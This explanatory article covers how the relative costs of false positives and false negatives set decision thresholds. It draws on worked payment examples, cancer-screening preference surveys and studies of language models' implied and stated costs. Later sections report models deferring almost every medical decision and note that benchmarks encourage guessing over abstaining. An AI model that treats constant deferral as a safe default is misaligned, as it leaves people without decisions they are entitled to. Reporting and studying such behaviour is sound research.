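# Asking users about their own costs of error before an AI acts or advises

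## What are costs of error, and how do they decide the right action?

An AI assistant that manages someone's bills, email or calendar often has to act before it knows the facts. It may do something that turns out to be unnecessary, or fail to do something that turns out to be needed. People differ in which mistake they consider worse. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the better action depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be for the person affected. Usually that person knows how bad each mistake would be but the assistant does not, so the assistant must either ask or assume.

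A false positive is acting, or raising an alarm, when the condition that would justify it is absent, as when a smoke detector sounds over burnt toast. A false negative is failing to act when that condition is present, as when the detector stays silent during a fire. The costs of error are how bad each mistake is for the person concerned, written c_FP for a false positive and c_FN for a false negative. These costs aren't limited to money. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper about software that classifies cases when some mistakes are worse than others, Elkan (2001) also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

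The right action also depends on the probability p, between 0 and 1, that the event in question will occur or has occurred. The assistant can soundly act on p only if it is well calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, if a well-calibrated assistant gives each of many payments a 0.2 chance of fraud, about one in five of them is fraudulent.

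### The action threshold

If the assistant acts, it makes an error only when the thing is not so, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of acting, meaning the average over many such cases, is therefore (1 − p) c_FP. If it does not act, it makes an error only when the thing is so, and the expected cost is p c_FN. The two options are equally good when

(1 − p) c_FP = p c_FN

Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in p gives c_FP = p (c_FP + c_FN), and so the balance point is

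p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule and applies it to everyday cases, including a student who may drop out of college. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 0.091. A college with those costs should offer support even to a student with only a one in ten chance of leaving.

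### One payment, two people

Suppose an assistant handles payments for Ana and Ben. Each receives a supplier's invoice with changed bank details, and the assistant puts the probability of fraud at 0.2 in both cases. It can either hold the payment or make it. Holding counts as acting, so holding a legitimate payment is a false positive and paying a fraudulent invoice is a false negative. Ana's supplier is patient, so a false positive would cost her only 100, while a false negative would cost her 2,000. Ben's supplier would respond to a held payment by stopping a delivery he depends on, so a false positive would cost him 3,000, while a false negative would cost him 500.

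| | Wrongly held payment (c_FP) | Paid fraud (c_FN) | Cost ratio (c_FN / c_FP) | Threshold (p*) | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.048 | 80 | 400 |
| Ben | 3,000 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.857 | 2,400 | 100 |

The assistant should hold Ana's payment and pay Ben's, although the evidence and estimated risk are the same for both. Better fraud detection would not necessarily lead to the same action for both, because the right actions differ at any fraud probability between 0.048 and 0.857. Outside that range, the difference in their costs doesn't affect the choice. The assistant should hold both payments at 0.95 and pay both at 0.01.

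Calibration matters more to Ana than to Ben in this example. If only 4% of the invoices that the assistant rated at 0.2 were fraudulent, it should pay Ana's invoice after all, because 0.04 is below her threshold. The right action for Ben would not change.

The costs affect the choice only through their ratio, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by c_FP gives p* = 1 / (1 + c_FN / c_FP). Elkan notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number is like changing currency and doesn't change the best decision. If Ana's costs were 1 and 20 instead of 100 and 2,000, the assistant should still hold.

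The absolute size of the costs determines how much a wrong choice loses. Subtracting one expected cost from the other gives the loss from taking the worse action:

(c_FP + c_FN) × |p − p*|

For Ana this is 2,100 × 0.152, or 320, which is the gap between 400 and 80 in the table. With costs of 1 and 20 it would be 3.20, and few people would want an assistant to interrupt them over that. The formula also shows that an error about someone's costs does little harm when the probability is close to their true threshold, because the two actions are then almost equally good.

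### What happens when nobody states the costs

An assistant that acts without knowing a person's costs still applies some threshold, even if its designers never chose one. Its default loss is the set of error costs it applies when nobody has stated any. The most familiar default treats both errors as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms, which try to maximize correct answers, implicitly use this threshold.

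If the assistant assumes equal costs of error, it pays both invoices, since 0.2 is below the threshold of 0.5. Ben loses nothing by this. Ana's expected cost is 400, compared with 80 if the assistant held her payment, so the default costs her 320 in expectation. No single default serves both of them at this level of risk. A more cautious threshold, such as 0.1, would protect Ana, but the assistant would also hold Ben's payment, raising his expected cost from 100 to 2,400.

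The costs can also vary from case to case for the same person or firm. In Elkan's illustration of credit card fraud, a bank that refuses a legitimate purchase annoys a customer, at a cost of $20, and forgoes a gain of 2% of the purchase. A bank that approves a fraudulent one loses the whole sum and forgoes the $20 benefit of stopping the fraud. For a $100 purchase, these costs are $22 and $120, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.15. For a $1,000 purchase, they are $40 and $1,020, and the threshold falls to about 0.04. It can therefore be rational to refuse a large purchase that is very probably legitimate. Ana's figure of 2,000 likewise applies to this invoice, and an assistant that reused it for a smaller one would get her costs wrong.

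Each cost is how much worse off the error leaves the person than the right action would have in the same circumstances. Elkan criticises the costs published with a set of German credit records, which were 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for any correct decision. These figures are inconsistent as a record of the bank's money, because a refusal leaves its cash the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, yet the cost is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. They still work for a single choice, because refusing the good customer leaves the bank 1 worse off than lending would have, and lending to the bad one leaves it 5 worse off than refusing would have. The figures for Ana and Ben are also differences of this kind, so they are suitable for choosing between two actions but not for accounting.

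### Uncertainty about facts, wishes and costs

When Ana's invoice arrives, the assistant may be uncertain about three things. It may not know whether the new bank details are genuine, and a telephone call to the supplier would help with that. It may not know what Ana wants done, if she told it to "settle the usual invoices" and this supplier is new, and an ordinary clarifying question would help with that. It may also not know how bad each error would be for her, which neither the call nor the clarifying question would reveal. Suppose her instruction is clear (pay invoices unless the risk is too high) and no further evidence about the bank details is available. The assistant still cannot tell whether a risk of 0.2 is too high until it knows how bad a late payment and a fraud would each be for her.

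Instructions that sound complete often leave the user's costs of error unclear. If Ana told the assistant to "be careful with payments," she would mean that it should hold doubtful invoices, while Ben would mean that no supplier should ever have to wait.

Doctors also have to judge facts and costs separately. *How do physicians decide to treat*, a study of the threshold model in practice, gives the example of a patient with a sore throat. A throat swab can help the physician judge how likely a streptococcal infection is, but not whether the benefits of an antibiotic outweigh its harms, which the physician has to judge separately.

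Yamin and colleagues test how language models respond when one of the two costs is missing. They take a complete problem, such as that of the student who may drop out, and replace the sentence giving one cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, for instance that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The task and the evidence about the student stay the same, but there is no longer a threshold for deciding. They count a response as correct if it reports the probability, names the missing cost and makes no decision. This strict standard suits a test better than some real tasks, where abstention, which means declining to answer or act, can be a third action with its own cost. If an assistant makes no decision about Ben's invoice, the invoice stays unpaid, which is the expensive outcome for him if it is genuine.

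Elicitation is finding out a person's costs or preferences by asking or by offering choices. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose a simple form of it for physicians. The physician rates, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and how much they would regret giving an unnecessary one. In the worked example, the ratings are 60 and 30, so failing to treat is twice as bad as treating needlessly, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%.

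At a fraud probability of 0.2, holding a payment is right whenever paying a fraudulent one would be more than four times as bad as holding a legitimate one. An assistant may therefore only need to know whether Ana's cost ratio is above or below four. Whether even that is worth interrupting her for depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if she answers before the decision.

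### Acting and advising

An assistant that acts has to use a threshold, because it must either hold the payment or pay it. An assistant that advises can sometimes avoid one by giving only the probability. "There is a one in five chance that this invoice is fraudulent" is equally true for Ana and Ben, and each can weigh it against costs that they know and the assistant does not. But the recommendation "I would hold this payment" includes a judgement that 0.2 is high enough to justify holding it, and if Ben follows it, he takes on the expected cost of 2,400.

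Elkan recommends that people who build classifiers train them on the data as it stands, to get good probability estimates, and consider the costs of error only when making a decision. The same estimate can then serve people whose costs differ.

Even an assistant that only reports probabilities has to choose which invoices to mention. It can interrupt Ben needlessly (a false positive) or fail to warn him about a fraud (a false negative). Reading a warning takes Ben a minute, so his threshold for receiving one may be far below his threshold for holding a payment.

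### Where the threshold comes from

Statisticians recognised that some errors are worse than others before they had a general way to put costs on them. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared a statistical test with a court. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals, and on the ethical views of the day. Mathematics could be used to control the two risks, but the investigator had to decide how to balance them. Their method fixed the rate of one error and made the other as rare as possible, so nobody had to state a cost.

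Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, made the costs of error explicit. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, traces the loss function, which assigns a cost to each possible error, to a paper Wald published in 1939. In lectures given in 1941, Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, weighted every error by its relative importance. He held that choosing the weights was neither a mathematical nor a statistical question, and that the statistician had to do it first, based on the purpose of the inquiry. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, also discusses the equal-cost default, a simplified loss of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for any wrong one, for its theoretical interest.

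Wald doubted in the lectures that anyone could meaningfully put numbers on prior beliefs. The threshold formula weighs losses by their probability, but he preferred to choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. A reader who shares his doubt still needs to know the costs of error. Going by the worst outcome alone, Ana should still hold, because her worst loss would be 100 instead of 2,000, and Ben should still pay, because his would be 500 instead of 3,000.

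Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published the medical version of this threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it. The benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who does not have the disease. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). This is the same threshold as p*, since B is the cost of a false negative and H the cost of a false positive. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

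Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that the original model did not explicitly account for the decision-maker's own values. A doctor could fill in B and H from trial data on deaths and complications and get one threshold for every patient. Their revised model multiplies the harm of treatment by a weight for how bad the patient considers it, relative to the disease. A patient who minds the side effects twice as much then has twice the threshold, because the side effects also affect sick patients and reduce what they gain from treatment.

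## How much do people differ in which errors they would rather avoid?

If nearly everyone weighed the two errors alike, an assistant could apply one threshold to all its users without asking them. Ana and Ben differ enormously but are invented, while for real people we have figures from surveys about cancer screening. Screening healthy people prevents some deaths but also raises many false alarms, and researchers have asked thousands of people how many false alarms they would accept for each death avoided.

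The answer is close to a cost ratio. If a woman would accept at most 30 false positives to avoid one death, she treats that death as about 30 times worse than a false alarm. Her threshold is then 1 / (1 + 30), or about 3.2%, so she should have a follow-up test whenever the chance that it averts a death is higher than that. This is a simplification, because finding a cancer early does not always save the patient, but it makes her threshold comparable to Ana's and Ben's.

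Cancer is also an unusual case because people fear that a missed cancer will be fatal. Designers cannot use these surveys to estimate how much people differ over held payments or filtered email. But the surveys do test whether people differ at all, in a field where one might expect most of them to agree.

### Differences within one survey

*Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening* (Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid, 2018) reports a discrete choice experiment with 812 French women aged 40 to 74. Researchers use this method to estimate how much of one outcome people would trade for another, based on their repeated choices between hypothetical options. Each woman made eight choices between two screening programmes and no screening. The programmes varied in deaths, false positives and five other features, including cost and travel time. A false positive meant an invasive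 test, such as a biopsy, that found no cancer.

On average, the women would accept 47.8 false positives per breast cancer death avoided. A second model, which let the trade-off vary between women, gave a median of 27.2, with 95% of the women between 6.7 and 127.3. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 19 and correspond to thresholds of 13% and 0.8%.

The estimates at the ends of the distribution are the least reliable. Sicsic and colleagues assumed a distribution with a long upper tail, and they suspect that some extreme values came from women who misunderstood the question or paid little attention. But the middle of the distribution is also wide. They estimate that 63% of women would accept 20 false positives per death avoided and only 29% would accept 50, so about a third have a limit between 20 and 50.

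In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a possible test for ovarian cancer. The 250 women, from England and Wales, would accept an average of 205 false positives per death avoided. The weight they gave to a false positive had a standard deviation nearly as large as its average. At least once, 44% of the women chose no screening over both tests.

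People also differ in whether they weigh the errors at all. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave 1,018 UK adults nine choices each about screening for an unnamed cancer and sorted them statistically into groups. About two-thirds wanted screening almost regardless of its harms. Their modelled probability of preferring screening to no screening was between 76% and 92% even for a programme that prevented no cancers or deaths. About a quarter traded benefits against harms. The remaining 8 to 10% were unlikely to choose any programme like those the UK now runs.

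A cost ratio suits the quarter of respondents who made trade-offs, but it poorly describes those who would accept harms for no stated benefit. They may value the reassurance of a negative result, which the experiment left out, or they may not have believed or understood the numbers. Dennison and colleagues could not tell which, because they had dropped their comprehension questions after early respondents found them intimidating.

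Some people disagree about which errors are worth avoiding even when they understand the numbers. *Can you un-ring the bell?*, a Canadian study of how emotion influences screening decisions, describes women's reactions to official estimates for screening in their forties. Margaret, in her late fifties, thought that she could have been the one whose death was avoided, and considered the false positives and unnecessary biopsies worth it. Louisa, in her late thirties, thought of the women who would get the false alarms: "They're real women with real lives and real families and friends." Both understood that many women would suffer a false alarm so that one could live, but they disagreed about whether that was a good exchange.

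### Differences between surveys

American women seemed far more tolerant in an earlier survey. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, posted a questionnaire in 1997 and analysed the answers of 479 women who had not had breast cancer. They asked directly how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved by mammography (X-ray breast screening). Sixty-three per cent of the women thought 500 or more reasonable, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. Schwartz and colleagues put the real number of false positives per life saved between 30 and 200.

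These women also disagreed with one another, and about as many would accept fewer than 500 false alarms as would accept 10,000 or more. Inexperience with false alarms does not seem to explain the high figures, since 39% of 76 women who had already had a biopsy that found no cancer would accept 10,000 or more.

The gap between the American and French answers is harder to interpret. Most of the Americans accepted 500 false positives, nearly four times the top of the French range. The surveys were 19 years apart and the two groups of women may have had different values, but they were also given different tasks. The Americans could name a large number without giving anything up, and 62% of them did not want to take false positives into account when deciding about screening. The French women had to choose between programmes, and a programme with fewer deaths could come with more false positives.

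The range of numbers shown to respondents may also influence their answers. Compared with no screening, the French programmes involved between 2.5 and 40 false positives per death avoided, and the ovarian programmes between 33 and 400. The ovarian estimate was about four times higher. For overdiagnosis, the detection and treatment of a cancer that would never have caused harm, the French women saw the higher range (0.5 to 30 cases per death avoided, against 0.1 to 1.6), and their estimate was higher, at 14.1 cases against 2.35. Respondents may judge whether a number is large by comparing it with the others they saw. However, the cancers and their follow-up procedures also differ, so the pattern is only suggestive.

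Studies sometimes weigh false positives against different benefits. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* (Mathioudakis, Salakari and colleagues, 2019) describes a European choice experiment in which over 60% of women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false positives per cancer found. The French average of 47.8 is much higher, but it is for avoiding a death, which is a larger benefit than finding a cancer.

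A designer who based a default threshold on the French average would set it at about 2%. The ovarian average would give 0.5%, and the typical American answer less than 0.2%. Comparisons within a survey are better evidence of whether people differ than comparisons between surveys, because everyone in a survey answered the same kind of question.

### How much of the spread is misunderstanding?

People who answer the same question may understand it differently. In *Women's Acceptance of Overdetection in Breast Cancer Screening*, Stiggelbout, Copp and colleagues (2020) surveyed 803 Dutch and Australian women aged 45 to 75. They explained overdiagnosis, then offered screening that would avoid five deaths per 1,000 women but lead to between 0 and 30 overdiagnosed cancers. Around half the women would always attend, even at 30, which is six overdiagnosed cancers for each death avoided. The survey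 didn't offer a higher ratio, so we don't know at what point those women would have declined screening.

Only 33% of the women then picked the correct description of overdiagnosis. Most of the others chose the description of a false positive, which is a much milder harm because further tests show there is no cancer to treat. When the unnecessary treatment was a mastectomy (removal of the breast), 52% of those who chose the false-positive description would always attend, compared with 37% of those who answered correctly.

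Misunderstanding therefore appears to have made the women seem more tolerant than they were. It cannot explain all the disagreement, because even among the women who answered correctly, 37% attended at every ratio and 63% refused at some point. Acceptance also tended to be highest for whichever treatment the women considered first, so some may still have been forming a view as they answered.

Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, found that only 29% of their UK respondents had heard of overdiagnosis. Some respondents would accept no overdiagnosis, while others would accept it in every person screened. Mathioudakis and colleagues take the answer "everyone" as a sign that these respondents had not understood the idea. If an assistant asked such people how bad each error would be for them, it could record a precise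 answer to a question they had not understood.

### Can an assistant guess from who the person is?

If age, health or education predicted which errors people would rather avoid, an assistant could use a different default for each group. Sicsic and colleagues found that women in poor health would accept 43% fewer false positives than women in good health, and that executives would accept 28% more than unemployed women.

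In other surveys, personal traits predicted people's preferences poorly or inconsistently. Dennison and colleagues found no social or demographic trait that consistently predicted a person's group across their two samples. In the ovarian study, personal characteristics, including health beliefs, explained very little of who declined screening. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that people aged 50 or over accepted less overdiagnosis and that more educated people accepted more, but Stiggelbout and colleagues found no link with either age or education.

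The same person's answer may also change with the disease. Respondents in the UK survey accepted less overdiagnosis in screening for bowel cancer than for breast or prostate cancer. The preferences a person states about errors in one decision may therefore not apply even to a closely related one.

### Clinicians agree on the direction

Woo, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Complexity of Lung Cancer Surveillance Practices*, interviewed 13 clinicians in California about a hypothetical program that would estimate a lung cancer survivor's risk of a second lung cancer. Most preferred a program with more false positives to one with more false negatives. One explained that missing an early recurrence is worse than overtreating. Another agreed but warned about taking biopsies of harmless growths, and wanted modelling to find the best threshold.

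This is a small group from two linked health systems, and some of its members had helped to develop a similar tool. Even if everyone in it preferred false positives, that would not settle the level of risk at which the program should flag a patient, because the preference only shows that they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The interviewers mentioned one patient with a five-year risk of about 6% and another with a risk of 1.3%. Suppose three clinicians all prefer false positives, but regard a miss as 10, 50 and 100 times worse than a false alarm, respectively. Their thresholds would be 9.1%, 2.0% and 1.0%, so the program should flag neither patient for the first clinician, only the higher-risk patient for the second, and both for the third.

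### When the differences change the action

Differences in costs matter only when the probability falls between people's thresholds, so a single default will not always fail. The table gives a rough idea of how often it would fail, using the French acceptance rates that Sicsic and colleagues estimated and assuming that the default is whatever the majority would choose.

| False positives per death avoided | Chance that a follow-up test averts a death | Women who would accept | Women the majority default fails |
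|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 63% | 37% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 48% | 48% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 39% | 39% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 29% | 29% |

At 10 false positives per death avoided, a default of screening suits nearly everyone, and asking would change few decisions. At 30, either default would be wrong for about half the women. A default of screening below 7, or of not screening above 127, would be wrong for only 2 or 3% of them. The American estimate for real mammography is 30 to 200, which includes both the ratio at which French women divide evenly and ratios at which almost all of them would decline.

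Dennison and colleagues found the same mixture of agreement and division. The two-thirds who wanted screening in any case and the quarter who weighed its harms would probably both accept a programme like the UK's for bowel cancer, but would probably disagree about programmes like those for breast and cervical cancer. Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies and found that support for screening fell as its net benefit shrank, most clearly among women in their forties. When the net benefit was low, most women in their forties might not think screening worth the harms, though a large majority of those in their fifties might still prefer it. Pillay and colleagues have low certainty in both findings.

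A default can also be wrong for someone without harming them much. If a follow-up test has a 3.2% chance of averting a death, the median French woman, with a ratio of 27.2, should narrowly decline it. Testing her by default would cause a loss equivalent to only 0.09 of a false positive. By the same measure, a woman with a ratio of 6.7 would lose 0.75 if tested, and a woman with a ratio of 127.3 would lose 3.1 if left untested.

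An unnecessary test can do no more harm than one false positive, but the harm from omitting a needed test has no such limit. If a false positive is about equally bad for everyone and a miss is much worse, it is safer to lean towards testing by default when nobody can ask the person what they prefer. The second condition holds for almost all the French women, since even a ratio of 6.7 makes a miss far worse than a false positive.

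Ana and Ben, by contrast, disagree even about which error is worse, so a default that guards more against one error could be bad for one of them.

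## What costs do language models assume, and do they follow those they are given?

Developers generally don't state what costs a language model assigns to different errors by default, so researchers have to estimate them from the model's choices. Asking users about their own costs can improve on the default only if the model then chooses differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

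### Inferring a model's costs from its choices

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated the costs implied by models' medical decisions about structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

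The method uses two separate conversations about each patient. In one, the model reads the clinical evidence and states the probability that the patient has the condition. In the other, it reads the same evidence and either diagnoses the condition, rules it out or defers the decision. The researchers need both replies because the same choice can have different explanations. A model that diagnoses heart disease may give it a high probability, or may give it a low probability but treat a miss as much worse than a false alarm. If the model gives a patient a 0.2 probability of heart disease but diagnoses it rather than ruling it out, it is acting as though a miss were at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

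Deferring has a cost too, written c_defer, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill. At probability p, the expected costs of the three actions are:

- diagnose: (1 − p) c_FP
- rule out: p c_FN
- defer: c_defer

Suppose that c_FP is 1, c_FN is 4 and c_defer is 0.5. Ruling out then has the lowest expected cost below a probability of 0.125, diagnosing has the lowest above 0.5, and deferring has the lowest in between. Adding the option of a diagnostic test gave Pauker and Kassirer two thresholds in the same way. If c_defer were only 0.02, deferring would have the lowest expected cost at every probability between 0.005 and 0.98.

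Models do not choose with perfect regularity, so the researchers fit a discrete-choice model, which infers preferences from choices, as the cancer screening experiments did. It assumes that an action is more likely the lower its expected cost:

probability of an action = exp(−its expected cost) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three actions

With the costs above and a p of 0.3, the expected costs are 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring. The formula gives a 35% chance of diagnosing, 21% of ruling out and 43% of deferring. If all three costs were ten times larger, the chance of deferring would be 88%. Deferring is the best action in both cases, and the overall size of the costs reflects only how reliably the model picks it. The researchers search for the costs that make the model's actual choices most probable, and report only the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

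The estimates depend on the model's stated probabilities being close to those it acts on. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median ratios changed by at most 2.5%, so random error is not a serious problem. The estimated ratio would still be wrong for a model that always acted on a higher probability than it stated, although several other ways of asking for the probability gave similar results.

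### Models describe their own costs badly

When the researchers asked the models which costs they use, both for each medical task in general and for particular patients, every model reported a higher cost ratio than its choices implied. The table shows how often each model's choice had the lowest cost under various sets of costs. The first two columns use the costs that the model reported, and the other four use costs inferred from its choices in that condition.

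| Model | Reported, in general | Reported, per patient | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Inferred, true probability supplied | Inferred, model's own probability supplied | Inferred, costs stated in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 99% | 100% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 91% | 85% | 77% |
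| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match the model's choice about a third of the time. The choices of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its own reported costs less often than that. For every model, the inferred costs matched the choices more often than the reported costs did, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same choices.

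Some models deferred almost every time in some tasks, as if deferring had almost no cost. Constant deferral makes their choices easy to predict, so a high figure in the third column is not necessarily a sign of careful weighing. It also has a cost of its own, as it would for Ben's unpaid invoice, even though it may look like a safe default.

The default also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added a probability to the ordinary prompt, the models deferred less and their implied costs changed, even when the probability was one the model itself had stated in another conversation. A developer who measures a model's default with one prompt therefore cannot assume that it will hold in a product that uses another.

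### Stated costs usually help, but not always

In another condition, the researchers told each model the three costs to use and estimated its ratios again. They measured how far each model moved towards the stated costs in doublings, so a model that moved from a ratio of 2 to 4 when told to use 8 had gone halfway.

The models' ratios usually moved toward the target. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near it, but moved away from it in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 moved away in 25% of settings and was the most likely of the models to stop short. Llama tended to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move away from the target. Moves away from the target were more common for the ratio of misses to false alarms, which a user's answer about errors would set, than for the cost of deferring.

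The last column of the table compares the models' choices with the costs they seem to have adopted, which could differ from those in the prompt, so it does not show how often the models followed the stated costs. Yamin and colleagues therefore also compared the actual reduction in losses with two predictions. The correlation was 0.56 with the reduction expected if the model had adopted the stated costs exactly, and 0.91 with the reduction expected from the costs it did adopt. The models thus seem to have fallen short mainly because they adopted the wrong costs, and less because they chose haphazardly.

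### Newer models in emergency triage

The results are better for newer models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at three levels of reasoning each. The models read 1,248 variants of patient descriptions written by clinicians and decided whether to recommend emergency care. A false negative was a missed emergency, and a false positive was an unnecessary referral.

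Without instructions about costs, the models' implied ratios favoured avoiding missed emergencies, moderately to strongly depending on the model and its reasoning level. A hospital that upgraded its model, or lowered its reasoning level to save money, could therefore change its triage policy without intending to.

The triage descriptions came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reported to run on the small model GPT-5-mini. It recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies and about 10% of non-emergencies. The larger models caught 94 to 100% of the same emergencies, with false alarms in 12 to 28% of the other cases. The probabilities GPT-5-mini gave still ranked the cases well, which suggests that the service's misses did not come from an inability to recognise emergencies. For every model tested, a randomly chosen emergency had at least a 95% chance of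 getting a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency.

When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's failure to catch emergencies came from the costs it implicitly applied. Those costs do not explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The researchers also could not reproduce ChatGPT Health itself, whose instructions and safeguards are not public.

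They then stated seven cost ratios in ordinary language, from 1:100 to 100:1. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed these closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, and the DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off, barely adjusted to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Stating the equivalent probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results.

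This is the most encouraging evidence that models can use a person's answer, but the task was easier than in the diagnosis study. The models chose between two actions instead of three and had a single ratio to apply. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from the simpler choice.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it matters how the costs are put. They gave nine models decisions about screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each decision came in three forms that should lead to the same action:

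- act if the probability is above 1/(r + 1);
- a false negative costs r times as much as a false positive;
- acting is a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not.

They used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r. An r of 19 gives a threshold of 5%, close to Ana's 4.8%. Of the three models whose thresholds they present in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed closest to the instructed threshold, and the form of the question made little difference to it. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B was less accurate still. The weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. Such a model could therefore act differently depending on whether the software passed on Ana's costs as costs or as odds.

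### The option of not answering

The assistant is often unsure whether its own answer is right, for instance when Ana asks which tax rule applies to an invoice. It can answer or abstain, and a wrong answer may be much worse for her than none. Deciding when to answer based on confidence is called selective prediction. Its standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

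Chow's rule sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of abstaining at c. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining has a lower expected cost when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is above 1 − c. For example, if the cost of abstaining is a quarter of the cost of an error, the system should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With only two possible answers, the better one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so abstaining is never the better choice if its cost is at least half that of an error.

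Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a scoring rule for language models that has the same effect. They argue that most tests encourage models to guess, because an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer. Under their rule, the prompt states a threshold t, and the scores are:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 0 for abstaining
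- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t). This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that, after a change of scale, this rule is Chow's with a rejection cost of 1 − t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. If it is only 70% sure, its expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9, and even the model that is 80% sure should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1.

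This is the action threshold again, with answering as the action. A wrong answer is a false positive and leaves the user t/(1 − t) worse off than an abstention would have. Abstaining when the answer would have been right is a false negative and costs 1. With these costs, the formula for p* gives t. A threshold of 0.75 therefore means a cost ratio (false negative to false positive) of one third, and 0.9 means one ninth.

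If a prompt states both a penalty and a threshold, the two must agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The same paper considers basing the penalty on real-world harm, but rejects this as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A test can avoid this difficulty by choosing a few thresholds and stating them. An assistant working for Ana can't, because it has to use her threshold.

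### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They abstained more as the threshold rose, so the instruction had some effect. But at 0.75 and 0.9 all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

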